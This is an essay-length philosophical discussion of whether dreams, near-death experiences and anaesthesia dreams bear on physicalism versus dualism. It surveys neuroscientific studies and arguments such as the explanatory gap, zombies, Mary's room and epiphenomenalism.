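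Two of Solms's patients had lost only the visual part of their dreams. Both had damage towards the middle of the brain where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, an area that includes higher visual cortex. In 1883, the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot described a similar patient, who could no longer picture things when awake and said that he now dreamed only in words. *The Phenomenology of Offline Perception* also notes that waking and dreamed images can disappear together after brain damage. But people with lifelong aphantasia often have visual dreams, even though they cannot picture things when awake.

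Critics doubt that patients who report no dreams have really stopped dreaming. Solms mostly relied on interviews, and healthy people who say they never dream often report dreams when researchers wake them from REM sleep. An injured person may also sleep badly or forget more. In 2004 Matthias Bischof and Claudio Bassetti described a stronger case, a 73-year-old woman who lost her dreams after strokes at the back of both sides of her brain. Her REM sleep was normal, but she reported no dreams when they woke her from it. She probably wasn't just forgetting her dreams by morning, though she might have forgotten them as she woke.

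Forgetting explains the loss of a single feature less well. Someone who describes a dream with voices and a plot but no images has remembered the dream. If forgetting were the cause, he would have to forget what he saw but remember what he heard, night after night. Patients who report losing only faces or colour from their dreams are therefore better evidence than the much larger number who say they no longer dream. Their reports suggest that particular brain areas contribute particular content, as physicalists and interactionists both expect.

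### Dreams of people born blind

If a dream's visual content depends on how a brain has developed, people who have never seen should have different dreams from people who went blind later. In 1999 Hurovitz and colleagues analysed 372 dreams from 15 blind adults and found no visual images in the dreams of those blind from birth or early childhood. Their dreams contained sounds, touch, tastes and smells. In 2014 Amani Meaidi and colleagues compared the dreams of 11 people born blind, 14 who went blind later and 25 sighted people over four weeks. Those who went blind later still had visual dreams, but the images were less clear and colourful the longer they had been blind.

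Helder Bértolo and colleagues challenged this view in 2003. They woke ten people blind from birth and nine sighted people during the night and asked them to describe and draw their dreams. The blind participants described scenes in visual terms and made drawings much like those of the sighted participants. Reports with more visual content also followed sleep with less alpha activity, an EEG rhythm typical of people resting with their eyes closed.

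Nancy Kerr and William Domhoff replied that the drawings showed knowledge of space, not visual experience. A person can learn the shape of a table by touch, dream of walking round it, and draw it correctly without having had a visual image of it. Blind people also use words like "see" in ordinary conversation.

Alpha activity does not settle the matter either. Konkoly and colleagues found more alpha activity when lucid dreamers signalled that they could see nothing, which somewhat supports a link with visual content. But only three dreamers reported both seeing and not seeing, and the difference appeared across the whole head, not just over visual areas, so a drop in alpha could also accompany a vivid dream of touching something. On the whole, the evidence favours Kerr and Domhoff, though someone who has never seen may be unable to say whether an experience was visual, and sighted researchers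 cannot check.

In people born blind, the visual cortex often responds to sound and touch, including when they read Braille. Activity there is therefore not enough by itself for a visual sensation. The content of a dream seems to depend not only on where the activity occurs, but also on how the cortex has developed and what it connects to.

### A seen red and a dreamed red

Some of this evidence seems to be a problem for physicalists. Suppose the woman experiences the same red when she sees the apple and when she dreams of it, but the experience involves activity in her primary visual cortex (V1) only when she sees it. If one sensation can occur with two kinds of brain activity, it is hard to see how the sensation could be either of them.

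Seeing and dreaming do differ in the brain. In the 2016 analysis, decoders identified seen objects best from V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway, but identified dreamed objects best from higher areas, which are further along it. They also identified imagined objects better from the higher areas than from the lowest ones. When awake people close their eyes, alpha activity at the back of the head rises sharply, but Konkoly and colleagues found no reliable rise when lucid dreamers closed their eyes in the dream.

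Hong, Fallon and colleagues (2018), in *Rapid Eye Movements in Sleep Furnish a Unique Probe Into Consciousness*, argue that dreaming and waking perception rely on the same brain systems. They note that eye movements in REM sleep coincide with activity across many sensory and motor areas. *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade* describes recordings from single cells deep in the temporal lobe. The cells fired less just before these eye movements and more just after them, and they showed a similar pattern when awake patients looked at a new picture.

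The Kyoto decoder shows that seeing and dreaming share some brain activity, because weights learned from seeing also worked on dreams. It does not show that the activity is the same, as Hong and colleagues suggest. A partial resemblance is enough for a decoder to be right 60 or 70 per cent of the time, and none of the experiments compared a seen red with a dreamed red.

An identity theorist can reply that the activity in V1 is not part of the sensation. Like activity in the retina, it may be an earlier step that normally triggers the relevant process in higher visual areas. The vivid dreams of people with damage to V1 support this reply, as does the loss of colour from both dreams and sight after damage to the colour area. Another possible reply is that the two sensations are not exactly alike. If the dreamed red is fainter or less detailed, the theory predicts a difference in brain activity.

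Both replies could fail. Perhaps future recordings will show that two experiences of red are alike in every way the woman can detect, yet have no brain process in common. The identity theory, at least in the form that equates each *type* of sensation with one type of brain process, would then be in serious difficulty:

1. If the sensation of red is brain process *B*, then *B* occurs whenever the sensation does.
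2. The sensation of red occurs in a dream.
3. *B* does not occur in that dream.
4. Therefore, the sensation of red is not *B*.

Hilary Putnam made a similar objection in the 1960s using other animals. He argued that an octopus can presumably feel pain although its brain is very unlike ours, so pain cannot be one particular kind of brain state. Dreams would raise the same problem within a single person's brain.

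Physicalism itself could still be true. It rules out a difference in sensation without a physical difference, but it allows a physical difference without a difference in sensation. Two of Lewis's dot pictures can both be symmetrical although their dots differ, and two different brain states could likewise both be experiences of red. A physicalist could say, as functionalists do, that the two states share a role, such as making the woman think of ripe fruit and later say "red". A physicalist could instead say that each particular sensation is some brain event, without expecting all sensations of red to be the same kind of event. Both views mean giving up the comparison with lightning, which is always an electrical discharge, but neither requires anything non-physical.

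How finely one describes the brain also matters. No two sightings of the same apple involve exactly the same firing of the same cells, so even two waking experiences of red differ at the level of individual cells. Identity theorists have to find a description of brain activity broad enough to cover every experience of red and narrow enough to exclude experiences of green. Research on dreams will help to show whether such a description exists.

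### What remains of the content version

Eccles's premise that recordings do not show what a person is dreaming is false if it means they show nothing about the dream. Researchers have used recordings to identify some of the broad categories of things that three men dreamed of as they fell asleep, and to detect a dreamed hand movement in two people who had agreed beforehand to make it. Other recordings show that brain activity differs on average between dreams with and without faces, speech or movement. All of this is far less than the woman could say about her apple in one sentence.

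A defender of the argument can still say, correctly, that recordings do not show *all* of a dream's content. But the argument then needs the premise that recordings would show everything if dreams were only brain activity, and present methods give no reason to believe that. The Kyoto scans divided the brain into blocks three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of nerve cells, and averaged nine seconds of a signal that lags behind the cells' activity. Such a scan could easily miss the difference between a dreamed red and a dreamed green.

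Some of the decoder's apparent mistakes may be correct. Horikawa and Kamitani found that categories related to the reported object also scored highly, and they suggest that some of these things were in the dream but the dreamer did not mention them. For example, a man who describes a street may leave out the cars. Since researchers can check the decoder only against the reports, they cannot tell whether the decoder was wrong or the dreamer left something out.

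A failure to read dreams would be more informative if the method could be expected to succeed. Suppose researchers could record enough cells to tell reliably which shade of red an awake person was looking at. In case dreaming uses different activity from seeing, they then trained a decoder on hundreds of one person's dreams, and it still could not distinguish red dreams from green ones that the dreamer described with confidence. Physicalists would have to suppose that the recording had missed the relevant activity, which would become harder to believe each time a better recording also failed. Two dreams with different content but exactly the same brain activity would refute physicalism about dreams, unless something physical outside the brain accounted for the difference. Researchers are far from being able to run either test.

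Successfully reading dreams from brain activity would not refute dualism. James's theory that the brain transmits consciousness and Eccles's theory that the mind reads the cortex both allow a close match between brain activity and experience. An interactionist therefore doesn't need the content version of the argument from dreams, and Eccles had his own reason to expect that scientists would one day find the apple in the recordings.

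## Whether experience occurs when the brain is nearly silent

If some experiences occurred while the brain was inactive, a dualist would not need the content version. Ordinary dreams are not examples, because the brain is active throughout sleep. Better candidates are the bare awareness that some people report from dreamless sleep, dreams under anaesthesia, and the vivid experiences that some patients describe after their hearts have stopped. In each case the person reports the experience later, with a working brain, so we have to ask when it happened, what brain activity the instruments could have missed, and whether the memory could have formed afterwards.

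### Bare awareness in dreamless sleep

Advaita Vedanta, the Indian school to which Shankara belonged, holds that consciousness continues through dreamless sleep. Its traditional argument starts from what someone might say on waking: "I slept well and knew nothing." This sounds like a memory, and people can remember only what they have experienced, so the sleeper must have experienced the blank. Philosophers of the rival Nyaya school replied that she infers that she slept soundly from feeling rested and finding a gap in her memories. As *Consciousness Without Content* explains, Nyaya does not allow a cognitive state without an object, whereas Advaita does.

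The philosopher Evan Thompson has defended a modern version of the Advaita view. In 2016 he, Jennifer Windt and Tore Nielsen argued that researchers should not assume that all dreamless sleep is unconscious. Windt proposes that a sleeper who is not dreaming could still have "pure temporal experience", a sense of the present moment with nothing happening in it. All of these claims could be true even if awareness always requires a brain.

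The evidence is mostly people's own reports. Alcaraz-Sánchez, Demšar and colleagues (2022), in *Nothingness Is All There Is*, interviewed people about sleep in which they were aware but not aware of anything. *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth against declining sleep pressure* adds indirect evidence. People woken from light sleep felt they had been sleeping more deeply if they reported an experience than if they reported none. One explanation the researchers consider is that some of those who reported nothing had a faint sense of presence or of time passing.

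In 1997 Lynne Mason and colleagues studied 11 long-term practitioners of Transcendental Meditation who said they remained aware during sleep. In deep sleep, the meditators' EEGs had the usual slow waves, but with more theta and alpha activity than the EEGs of people who did not meditate. Several of the researchers worked at a university founded by the movement, and the recordings did not show when any awareness occurred.

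Even if people are sometimes aware in deep sleep, their brains are far from silent. Neurons pause during slow waves for only a fraction of a second at a time, and the brain still uses more than half as much sugar as it does during waking. Physicalism is compatible with a very simple experience during reduced brain activity.

### Dreams under anaesthesia

An anaesthetised patient can seem much less conscious than a sleeper, since even surgery does not wake her. *Dreaming during anaesthesia* (Sikka, Hu and Heifets, 2026) reviewed 157 studies with 87,866 participants. In large hospital trials, typically 3 to 8 per cent of patients recalled a dream, while in experiments with volunteers the figure was often 40 to 80 per cent. The reviewers think forgetting explains most of this gap. Hospital patients often receive several drugs and wake among distractions, and only about a fifth of the studies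 of adult patients included an immediate interview.

Only seven of the studies examined the neural correlates of these dreams, and they drew on about three groups of people, because several reanalysed the same recordings. For one of these groups, Simone Sarasso and colleagues gave six volunteers ketamine, six propofol and six xenon, then stimulated the cortex with magnetic pulses and recorded the response. All six people on ketamine reported dreams, and nobody else did. The response stayed near the site of the pulse under propofol, spread as one large, uniform wave under xenon, and was as complex under ketamine as in waking. But since only people on ketamine reported dreams, the difference may reflect the drug rather than the dreaming.

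Cameron Casey and colleagues avoided this problem by using serial awakening to compare people on the same drug. In the 20 seconds before people reported a dream, parts of the cortex had more fast activity relative to slow activity than before they reported no experience. This was true with the sedative dexmedetomidine and again with propofol. Siclari and colleagues found a similar difference in sleep.

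It is hard to tell when these dreams occur. The usual definition covers any experience that the patient *thinks* occurred between going under and waking up. Kate Leslie and colleagues found that surgical patients who reported dreams had more fast activity in the minutes before they woke, so some dreams may begin as the drug wears off. However, four studies linked dreams to deeper anaesthesia during the operation, while seven others found no link. Sikka and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows whether the dreams occur during surgery, during the gradual return of consciousness or just before waking. Very deep anaesthesia can flatten the EEG, but none of the seven studies placed a dream in such a period.

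### The AWARE studies of cardiac arrest

When the heart stops, the brain loses its blood supply at once. Angeli-Faez, Greyson and van Lommel (2025), in *Near-death experience during cardiac arrest and consciousness beyond the brain*, report that the faster EEG rhythms disappear after an average of about 6.5 seconds and the EEG is flat within 10 to 30 seconds. Yet between 6 and 20 per cent of survivors describe a near-death experience, which may include deep peace, a bright light, dead relatives or a view of their own body from above. Many call it more real than waking life. Angeli-Faez and colleagues take this as evidence that consciousness can continue without the brain.

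Two large studies have tried to test such reports. *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014) covered 2,060 cardiac arrests recorded at 15 hospitals. The researchers interviewed 140 survivors, and 101 of them completed a second interview. Of those 101, 9 per cent had had a near-death experience, and two people (2 per cent) remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation.

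To check for such perceptions, the hospitals had put up about a thousand high shelves, each holding a picture visible only from near the ceiling. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, 78 per cent of the arrests happened in rooms without a shelf, including those of both patients who remembered their resuscitation. The researchers therefore could not check anyone's claim against a picture.

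One of the two, a man of 57, remembered a mechanical voice saying "shock the patient". He also remembered looking down on his own body, a nurse and a stocky, bald man in blue. Hospital records confirmed the bald man's role and the use of a defibrillator with an automated voice. The researchers estimated that the patient had been aware for up to three minutes after his heart stopped.

The voice lets us time part of this memory, which makes it unusually good evidence that he took in something during the arrest. But no EEG recorded his brain activity, and resuscitation had begun immediately. He also saw the bald man the next day, which could have added details to his memory, and he said he did not know whether the voice had "really happened".

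In the second study, AWARE II, staff placed a tablet showing images near the patient and played the names of three fruits through headphones. Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues (2023), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation*, report that of 567 patients at 25 sites, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Eleven of the 28 had memories or perceptions that suggested consciousness, and six described a near-death experience. Nobody identified the image, and one person identified the fruits.

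That one success is weak evidence. Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring awareness in cardiac arrest studies*, point out that the words were "apple", "pear" and "banana", which are among the first fruits people would guess. Even if the patient wasn't guessing, they could have heard the words normally, since two of the 28 patients had regained some consciousness while staff were still compressing their chests.

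### Recordings during resuscitation

AWARE II also recorded brain activity during resuscitation. Huppert, Roellke and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship between cortical electrical responsiveness and changes in regional cerebral oxygenation (rSO2)*, analysed 85 of the arrests, 53 of which gave readable EEGs. The most common pattern, at 47 per cent, was widespread suppression of activity. Another 40 per cent was near-normal: 22 per cent delta waves, 12 per cent theta and 6 per cent alpha. The rest was abnormal activity. Alpha appeared as late as 35 minutes into resuscitation, and delta and theta as late as an hour.

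The brain can be active while the heart is stopped, because chest compressions can restore some blood flow. Parnia and colleagues also called the near-normal rhythms a possible marker of consciousness and of near-death experiences. But more than half of this activity consisted of delta waves, which are also typical of dreamless deep sleep.

Greyson and van Lommel (2024), in *AWAreness during REsuscitation and EEG activity*, make the stronger objection that the study never matched a near-death experience to any brain activity. Only two of the 28 people interviewed had EEG data, and neither remembered anything. Greyson and van Lommel also doubt that the researchers could separate brain signals from the effects of muscle activity and chest compressions, although the team took its readings during pauses in the compressions.

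Their main objection is correct, but it applies equally to their own view. If nobody who described a near-death experience had an EEG, the study did not match any such experience to a flat EEG either.

### When the experience happened

The case for consciousness without the brain therefore depends on finding another way to date the experience. A patient's heart stops, her EEG goes flat, blood flow partly returns, her brain recovers over hours or days, and someone interviews her after that. In the first AWARE study, interviews took place between three days and a year after the arrest. The experience could have happened in the first few seconds after her heart stopped, while blood flow was partial, or during the recovery. It could also be a memory that formed on waking, as Dennett suggested for dreams.

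Angeli-Faez and colleagues argue that near-death experiences do not begin while patients are still awake, because survivors should then remember their collapse, and they rarely do. They also cite a study by Bruce Greyson in which 10 per cent of 116 cardiac arrest survivors had near-death experiences, compared with 1 per cent of patients with other serious heart problems. But a brain starved of oxygen may fail to store memories of the moments before the collapse, and the difference in rates shows only that arrests make these experiences more likely, not when they occur.

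The best argument that experience occurs when the brain is nearly silent is that some patients accurately describe events that happened while they were unresponsive. In a review of 107 such cases, Janice Holden judged 92 per cent to be completely accurate, and independent sources had confirmed 34 per cent. However, these are published cases, and someone who had an out-of-body experience but described events wrongly has less reason to publish it.

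The most famous case is the singer Pam Reynolds's brain surgery in 1991. Surgeons cooled her to about 16°C, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her brain. Her EEG was flat, and her brainstem did not respond to loud clicks from speakers in her ears. She later described hearing a conversation about her small blood vessels, then seeing a tunnel, a light and dead relatives, and hearing "Hotel California" as she returned to her body. Staff and records largely confirmed what she had heard.

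Angeli-Faez and colleagues acknowledge that the events the patient described took place before and after the period without blood flow. They infer that she was conscious in between because she remembered one continuous story. But people remember dreams as continuous stories too, and two experiences an hour apart could join up in memory. She was under anaesthetic during the conversation, but anaesthetic occasionally fails to prevent hearing. Holden finds it odd that she never mentioned the clicks if she was hearing normally, but people can easily stop noticing a repeated sound, or forget it.

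A flat EEG also does not show that the whole brain is silent. In 2013 Daniel Kroeger and colleagues put cats into a coma so deep that the EEG was flat, and still recorded waves arising in the hippocampus. *Lapses of the Heart* notes that soon after cardiac arrest, blood flow may be absent in some brain areas, low in others and even increased in others, so small regions could be briefly active. None of this proves that such activity can support a rich experience.

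Patients use their brains to describe these experiences, so their brains must hold a memory of them. If an experience happened while the brain was silent, the mind must have kept the memory by itself, as Locke supposed an independent soul could, and passed it to the brain later. So even on the dualist account, the brain's memory formed after the silent period, and we cannot tell from its vividness when the experience occurred.

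Kant's version of the transmission theory predicts richer experience in a failing brain. Near-death experiences seem to fit this prediction, but at least four in five survivors report none. A defender can say that these survivors forgot their experiences, which is plausible after a loss of oxygen, but then interviews with survivors cannot test the prediction.

### Physiological explanations and their critics

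Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025) propose in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences* that when the brain's blood supply fails, oxygen falls, carbon dioxide builds up and the brain becomes more acidic. Cells then run short of energy, become easier to excite and release large amounts of neurotransmitters. In suffocating rats, serotonin rose to 100 to 200 times its normal level. The researchers suggest that serotonin produces calm by acting on one type of receptor and visions by acting on another.

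They also cite three studies in which people who reported near-death experiences were especially prone to REM intrusion, where features of REM sleep, such as paralysis or dreamlike imagery, occur while a person is awake. In another experiment, researchers recorded the EEGs of healthy volunteers as they fainted. Some volunteers had experiences resembling near-death experiences, and richer experiences were associated with stronger delta and theta activity. These slow waves therefore do not always mean that experience is absent.

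Recordings from dying patients are more suggestive but harder to interpret. In one study, two of four patients showed a surge of fast, coordinated activity after doctors withdrew life support, partly in the hot zone at the back of the cortex. All four died, so nobody could ask what they had experienced. Recordings from inside rodents' brain cells suggest that any experience is more likely to occur during the slow recovery after resuscitation. Martial and colleagues accept that the timing "remains open to debate".

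Greyson and Marieta Pehlivanova replied that the model leaves out too much, according to UVA School of Medicine's *New Model Fails to Explain Near-Death Experiences, Scientists Say* (2026). They argue that neurological hallucinations usually involve one sense and soon fade from memory, whereas near-death experiences involve several senses and are remembered for decades. The model draws on electrical stimulation of the temporo-parietal junction to explain out-of-body experiences, but they say this stimulation has never produced accurate perception of something the eyes could not see.

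Dreams weaken the first objection, since a sleeping brain routinely produces scenes with sights, sounds and movement, and people remember some dreams for life. The second depends on whether patients perceive things beyond the reach of their senses, which tests with hidden images have not confirmed. But the critics are right that the model is incomplete. Delgado-Ron (2026), in *Reappraising the claims of evolutionary continuity between thanatosis and near-death experiences*, notes that nobody has found a specific neural correlate of these experiences. Martial and colleagues also leave dualist theories out of their discussion, partly because a basic premise of neuroscience is that experience arises from the brain. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to limit a review, but it is not evidence against dualism.

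Parnia and colleagues offered a different explanation, that loss of blood flow removes the brain's usual inhibition and activates "dormant pathways". In *Reply to ‘Recalled experiences of death’*, Fritz, Martial and colleagues answer that no study of humans or animals has shown that such pathways exist.

### What would count against dependence on the brain

A convincing case would need to establish when the experience happened without relying on the patient's sense of time. Operations like Pam Reynolds's offer the best conditions, because surgeons plan when to stop the circulation. *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest* describes a study of whether research during such operations is feasible.

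Suppose electrodes on the cortex, in the hippocampus and in the brainstem all showed that activity had stopped. A computer then chose one of ten images at random, displayed it where nobody in the room could see it, and deleted it before any activity returned. After the operation, the patient described seeing the image and picked it out before anyone learned the answer. One correct choice would mean little, since a guess would be right one time in ten. But if *n* patients took the test, the chance that all of them would guess correctly is:

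(1/10)ⁿ

For four patients, that is one in 10,000. If other hospitals repeated the result, physicalists would have to explain how the patients got information that no sense organ could supply, when their brains could not process it. The result would also count against Eccles's theory.

No study has come close to this. In AWARE II, no patient identified the images, but this is only weak evidence that patients don't see from outside their bodies. Just six of the people interviewed had near-death experiences, and a patient who did look down from the ceiling might not have looked at the tablet. Repeated failures by patients who said they had looked directly at it would be much stronger evidence.

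## Whether a perfect match with brain activity would explain a sensation

Suppose no cardiac patient ever identifies a hidden image, and neuroscientists find a perfect match between sensations and brain activity. For example, a certain pattern of brain activity occurs whenever anyone experiences red, awake or dreaming, and at no other time. With a good enough recording, a researcher could tell the woman at breakfast that she had dreamed of something red before she mentioned it. Philosophers could still disagree about the nature of her sensation.

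### What a perfect match would leave open

An identity theorist would say that the sensation of red and the pattern of brain activity are the same thing, so neither can occur without the other. A property dualist would say that a law of nature connects the pattern with a non-physical felt redness, and Eccles would say that the mind reads the pattern. All three would expect the same match, so finding it would not favour any of them over the others.

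Other evidence could count against interactionism. If physiologists traced every cause of the woman's words and found only chemistry and electricity, interactionism would be hard to defend. Papineau notes in *The Problem of Consciousness* that the familiar modern arguments for physicalism all date from the mid-twentieth century and rely on some version of causal closure.

Even that discovery would not rule out property dualism, since a property dualist need not think that felt redness has physical effects. Smart recognised that no experiment could then decide between this view and the identity theory. The choice would depend partly on which theory is simpler, partly on whether each can account for what people know about their own sensations, and partly on whether the identity theory leaves something unexplained.

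### Levine's explanatory gap

The philosopher Joseph Levine introduced the term "explanatory gap" in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983). He compares the statements "heat is the motion of molecules" and "pain is the firing of C-fibres". C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use them to stand for whatever process turns out to match pain.

Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap* points out that someone who understands heat as molecular motion can see why it expands metals and flows from hot things to cold ones. But someone who accepts the statement about pain can still ask why that firing hurts, rather than tickling or feeling like nothing. Polger and Sufka note that the same puzzle arises for every brain process and every sensation. If certain cells in the colour area fired 60 times a second when people experienced red and 20 times a second when they experienced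 green, nothing about the faster rate would seem to suit red better than green.

Levine adapted an argument by Saul Kripke, who held that a true identity could not have been false. If heat is molecular motion, heat could not exist without it. People may think they can imagine heat without molecular motion, but Kripke thought they were imagining something else that produces the *sensation* of heat. A woman who dreams of touching a hot stove, for example, may feel heat although there is no hot stove.

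Pain is different from heat, because anything that feels like pain is pain. A burn from a dreamed stove can hurt even though the stove is not hot. Kripke therefore could not say that people who imagine pain without C-fibres are imagining only the sensation of pain, and he concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres. Levine thought the gap showed a failure to understand how pain could be physical, but not that pain isn't physical.

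### The hard problem and zombies

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, gives a general reason for expecting the gap to remain. He distinguishes the "easy problems" of consciousness, which concern what a system can do, from the "hard problem" of why any of this comes with experience. The easy problems include how people tell stimuli apart, how they report their own mental states, and how sleep differs from waking. He thinks solving them may take a century or two, but researchers know they have to find a mechanism that performs the function in question.

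Biologists explained the gene in this way. A gene is defined as something that stores hereditary information and passes it on, so once they had shown how DNA does this, there was no further question of why it counts as a gene. Chalmers argues that experience is different. Even if scientists explained how the woman's brain distinguishes red from green, stores a memory of her dream and produces her report, it would still make sense to ask why the dream looked like anything to her.

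He applies this to Francis Crick and Christof Koch's 1990 theory, which links consciousness to brain cells firing in rhythm 35 to 75 times a second. The rhythm might explain how the brain combines an apple's colour with its shape, but not why anyone experiences the result. Similarly, if a lack of slow waves in the hot zone always accompanied dreaming, researchers would know when dreams occur and perhaps how the brain constructs them, but they could still ask why that activity feels like something.

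People who believed in a vital force once made a similar claim about life, and biologists proved them wrong. Chalmers replies that the vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform functions such as growth and reproduction, and their doubts faded when biologists found mechanisms that could. He already accepts that physical mechanisms perform the brain's functions. He adds that the vital force was proposed to explain such functions, whereas experience is itself what needs explaining.

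A perfect match would still explain some things about sensations. Chalmers allows that how the brain processes colour might explain how colour experiences relate to one another, for example why orange looks closer to red than to green. Brain activity might also explain why dreamed text changes when the dreamer looks back at it. Physicalists can hope that such explanations will eventually cover everything anyone can describe about the dreamed red.

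Chalmers's best-known argument against physicalism uses *zombies*. A philosopher's zombie is an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences at all. The woman's zombie twin would lie in REM sleep with the red pattern in its brain, wake up and describe a red apple, but nothing would have looked red to it. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) set out the argument in four lines:

1. It is conceivable that zombies exist.
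2. If it is conceivable that zombies exist, it is possible that they exist.
3. If it is possible that zombies exist, consciousness is non-physical.
4. Therefore, consciousness is non-physical.

Chalmers does not believe zombies exist. "Possible" means only that the world could have contained them, perhaps with different laws of nature. The third line follows from the definition of physicalism, which rules out even the possibility of zombies.

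Most of the dispute concerns the first two lines. People can be wrong about what they can conceive. The mathematician Pierre de Fermat thought that 4,294,967,297 was a prime number, and he presumably found nothing incoherent in the idea. But it equals 641 × 6,700,417, so it could not have been prime. Chalmers answers that the argument depends on what remains conceivable after ideal reasoning, and that nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of a zombie. A physicalist can reply that nobody found Fermat's mistake for almost a century, and that brains are harder to understand than numbers.

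### What Mary could learn from a dream

Frank Jackson's *knowledge argument* (1982) concerns what a person can know. Mary, a brilliant scientist, has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. One day she leaves and sees something red. Jackson thinks she obviously learns something:

1. Before her release, Mary knows all the physical facts about human colour vision.
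2. There are facts about human colour vision that she does not know before her release.
3. Therefore, some facts about human colour vision are not physical.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a real scientist who resembled Mary. The psychologist Knut Nordby specialised in colour vision but could not see colours.

Mary might experience colour even in a grey room, because she might dream in colour. Nida-Rümelin's *What Mary Couldn't Know* (1995) rules this out by stipulating that Marianna, her version of Mary, has no colours in her dreams or fantasies. Jesse Butler's *Phenomenal Knowledge, Dualism, and Dreams* (2015) also brings dreams into the discussion of knowledge of what an experience is like.

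No one knows whether someone like Mary could dream in colour. People blind from birth seem to have no visual dreams, so a brain may need some experience of colour before it can dream in colour. But Mary's eyes are normal, and she has seen shapes all her life. Many people see coloured patches when they press on their closed eyes, so a brain like hers might produce colours without any coloured light.

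Suppose Mary does dream of a red tomato, and that dreams are experiences. She then learns what red is like without leaving the room. Alter explains in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* why this would not help physicalists, even though she would have needed nothing from outside. The knowledge argument requires that Mary cannot *deduce* what red is like from the physical facts, not that people can learn what red is like only by seeing it.

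Alter illustrates the difference with geometry. A person can learn that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees by proving it from Euclid's axioms. In his story, a visitor from the future instead gives her a device that puts her brain into the state of someone who knows the answer. Only the proof shows that the answer follows from the axioms. Like the device, Mary's dream would give her the knowledge without showing that it followed from anything in her textbooks.

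Alter is answering Daniel Dennett, who imagined a robot version of Mary that has never registered colour. The robot works out what state seeing red would have left it in and puts itself into that state. Alter considers this cheating, for the same reason. Dennett replied that he saw no important difference between deduction and other ways a knowledgeable person might enlighten herself. But the difference matters, because the dispute is about what follows from the physical facts.

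Under Dennett's cassette theory of dreams, if Mary's brain inserted the memory of a red tomato as she woke, she would know what red was like although nothing had ever looked red to her. Dennett describes a similar case, in which lightning rearranges Mary's brain into the state that seeing a red rose would have produced. Alter thinks it is reasonable to say that she would then know what red is like.

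Mary might not realise that the colour in her dream was red, because dreamed tomatoes can be blue and she has never seen a real red one. Nida-Rümelin's Marianna is in a similar position when she first sees coloured slides and does not know which of them matches the sky. But if Mary had recorded her brain activity during the night, she could look up the pattern in a complete list of neural correlates and learn that the colour she had dreamed is called red. Reading the list the day before would still not have shown her what the colour looked like.

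Some physicalists, including David Lewis, deny that Mary learns any fact. They say she gains abilities to remember, imagine and recognise red, much as someone who learns to ride a bicycle gains a skill. A remembered dream could give her all of these abilities. A dream she forgot at once is harder for them to explain, because it would leave her with no lasting ability, yet she seems to have known what red was like during the dream. Lewis could answer that she had the abilities briefly and then lost them, but it is more natural to say that she could imagine red because she knew what it was like.

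### Property dualism and the laws of experience

Chalmers accepts that Mary learns a new fact, and he thinks scientists should treat experience as a basic feature of the world. He compares this with nineteenth-century physics, when James Clerk Maxwell and others could not explain electromagnetism by mechanics and accepted electric charge as fundamental. In his view, *psychophysical laws* connect physical processes with experiences, as other laws connect charges with forces. He calls his position "naturalistic dualism" and sees nothing mystical in it.

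Such a law might imply that a person experiences red whenever the red pattern occurs in their brain, whether light from an apple or the sleeping brain itself started the pattern. A property dualist therefore expects dreams just as a physicalist does. Research on dreams could also help work out the laws. For example, if people with damage to the primary visual cortex can dream of red, the law for red cannot require activity there.

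Smart objects to the complexity of laws linking brain activity to sensations. His objection would be much weaker if these laws all followed from a few simple ones, as Chalmers hopes, but nobody has found those simple laws. Chalmers admits that such a theory would not explain why experience exists at all, and says that physics likewise does not explain why matter exists.

Chalmers's laws let brain activity produce sensations but not the reverse, because he thinks the physical laws already form a closed system. Felt redness therefore seems to have no effects, a view called epiphenomenalism. Jackson accepted this consequence at first but later gave up his argument largely because of it, according to the New Statesman (2025). The magazine gives the example of Robert Burns, whose sensation of a red rose inspired him to write a poem. Under epiphenomenalism, Burns's brain would have produced the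 same poem even if nothing had ever looked red to him.

### Whether people could know about sensations that do nothing

Epiphenomenalism also makes it hard to see how people know about their own sensations. Philosophers call this the "paradox of phenomenal judgment". Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, sets it out in eight steps, which amount to the following when applied to the woman with the apple:

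1. If epiphenomenalism is true, the woman could have had a zombie twin.
2. The same brain processes would make both of them say, "Red looks like this."
3. So both would have the same belief, formed in the same way.
4. The twin's belief would be false and unjustified.
5. If the twin's belief is unjustified, so is the woman's.
6. But the woman's belief is justified.
7. Therefore, epiphenomenalism is false.

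Chalmers rejects the third step. He thinks that when a person attends to her own experience of red, the experience becomes part of her belief, somewhat like humming a tune to say which tune one means. The zombie has no such experience, so it cannot have the same belief, even though it says the same words.

Robert Kirk objects that this does not explain how a sensation without effects could become part of anyone's thoughts. He imagines that a person's brain processes produce tiny electrical currents, which mirror those processes but affect nothing. Nobody would know about these currents. Sensations without effects would have the same relation to the brain, so it is unclear why people would know about them either.

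Yetter-Chappell answers that Kirk assumes the person is a physical thing, separate from her sensations, and that a dualist should instead hold that sensations are part of the person. The woman then needs no signal from her sensation of red, because the sensation belongs to her in a way that Kirk's currents do not. The reply is consistent, and it shows that the paradox depends partly on a physicalist idea of what a person is. But it requires dualism about the person as well as about her sensations, which is more than many property dualists wanted to accept.

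Yetter-Chappell also develops an account of memory for epiphenomenalists, and dreams show why they need one. At breakfast, the woman's sensation of red is over, so it cannot be part of what she is thinking. On their view, it did not cause her memory either, because the brain activity that accompanied it did. They can say that the memory is still a good sign of the sensation because the same activity caused both, just as a falling barometer is a good sign of a storm without causing it. But people can check a barometer by looking out of the window, while they can check a memory against a past sensation only by relying on another memory.

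The problem also applies to the lucid dreamers who signalled that they could see. Epiphenomenalism implies that their seeing did not cause the signals. An identity theorist can say that the seeing caused them, because on that theory it was a brain process.

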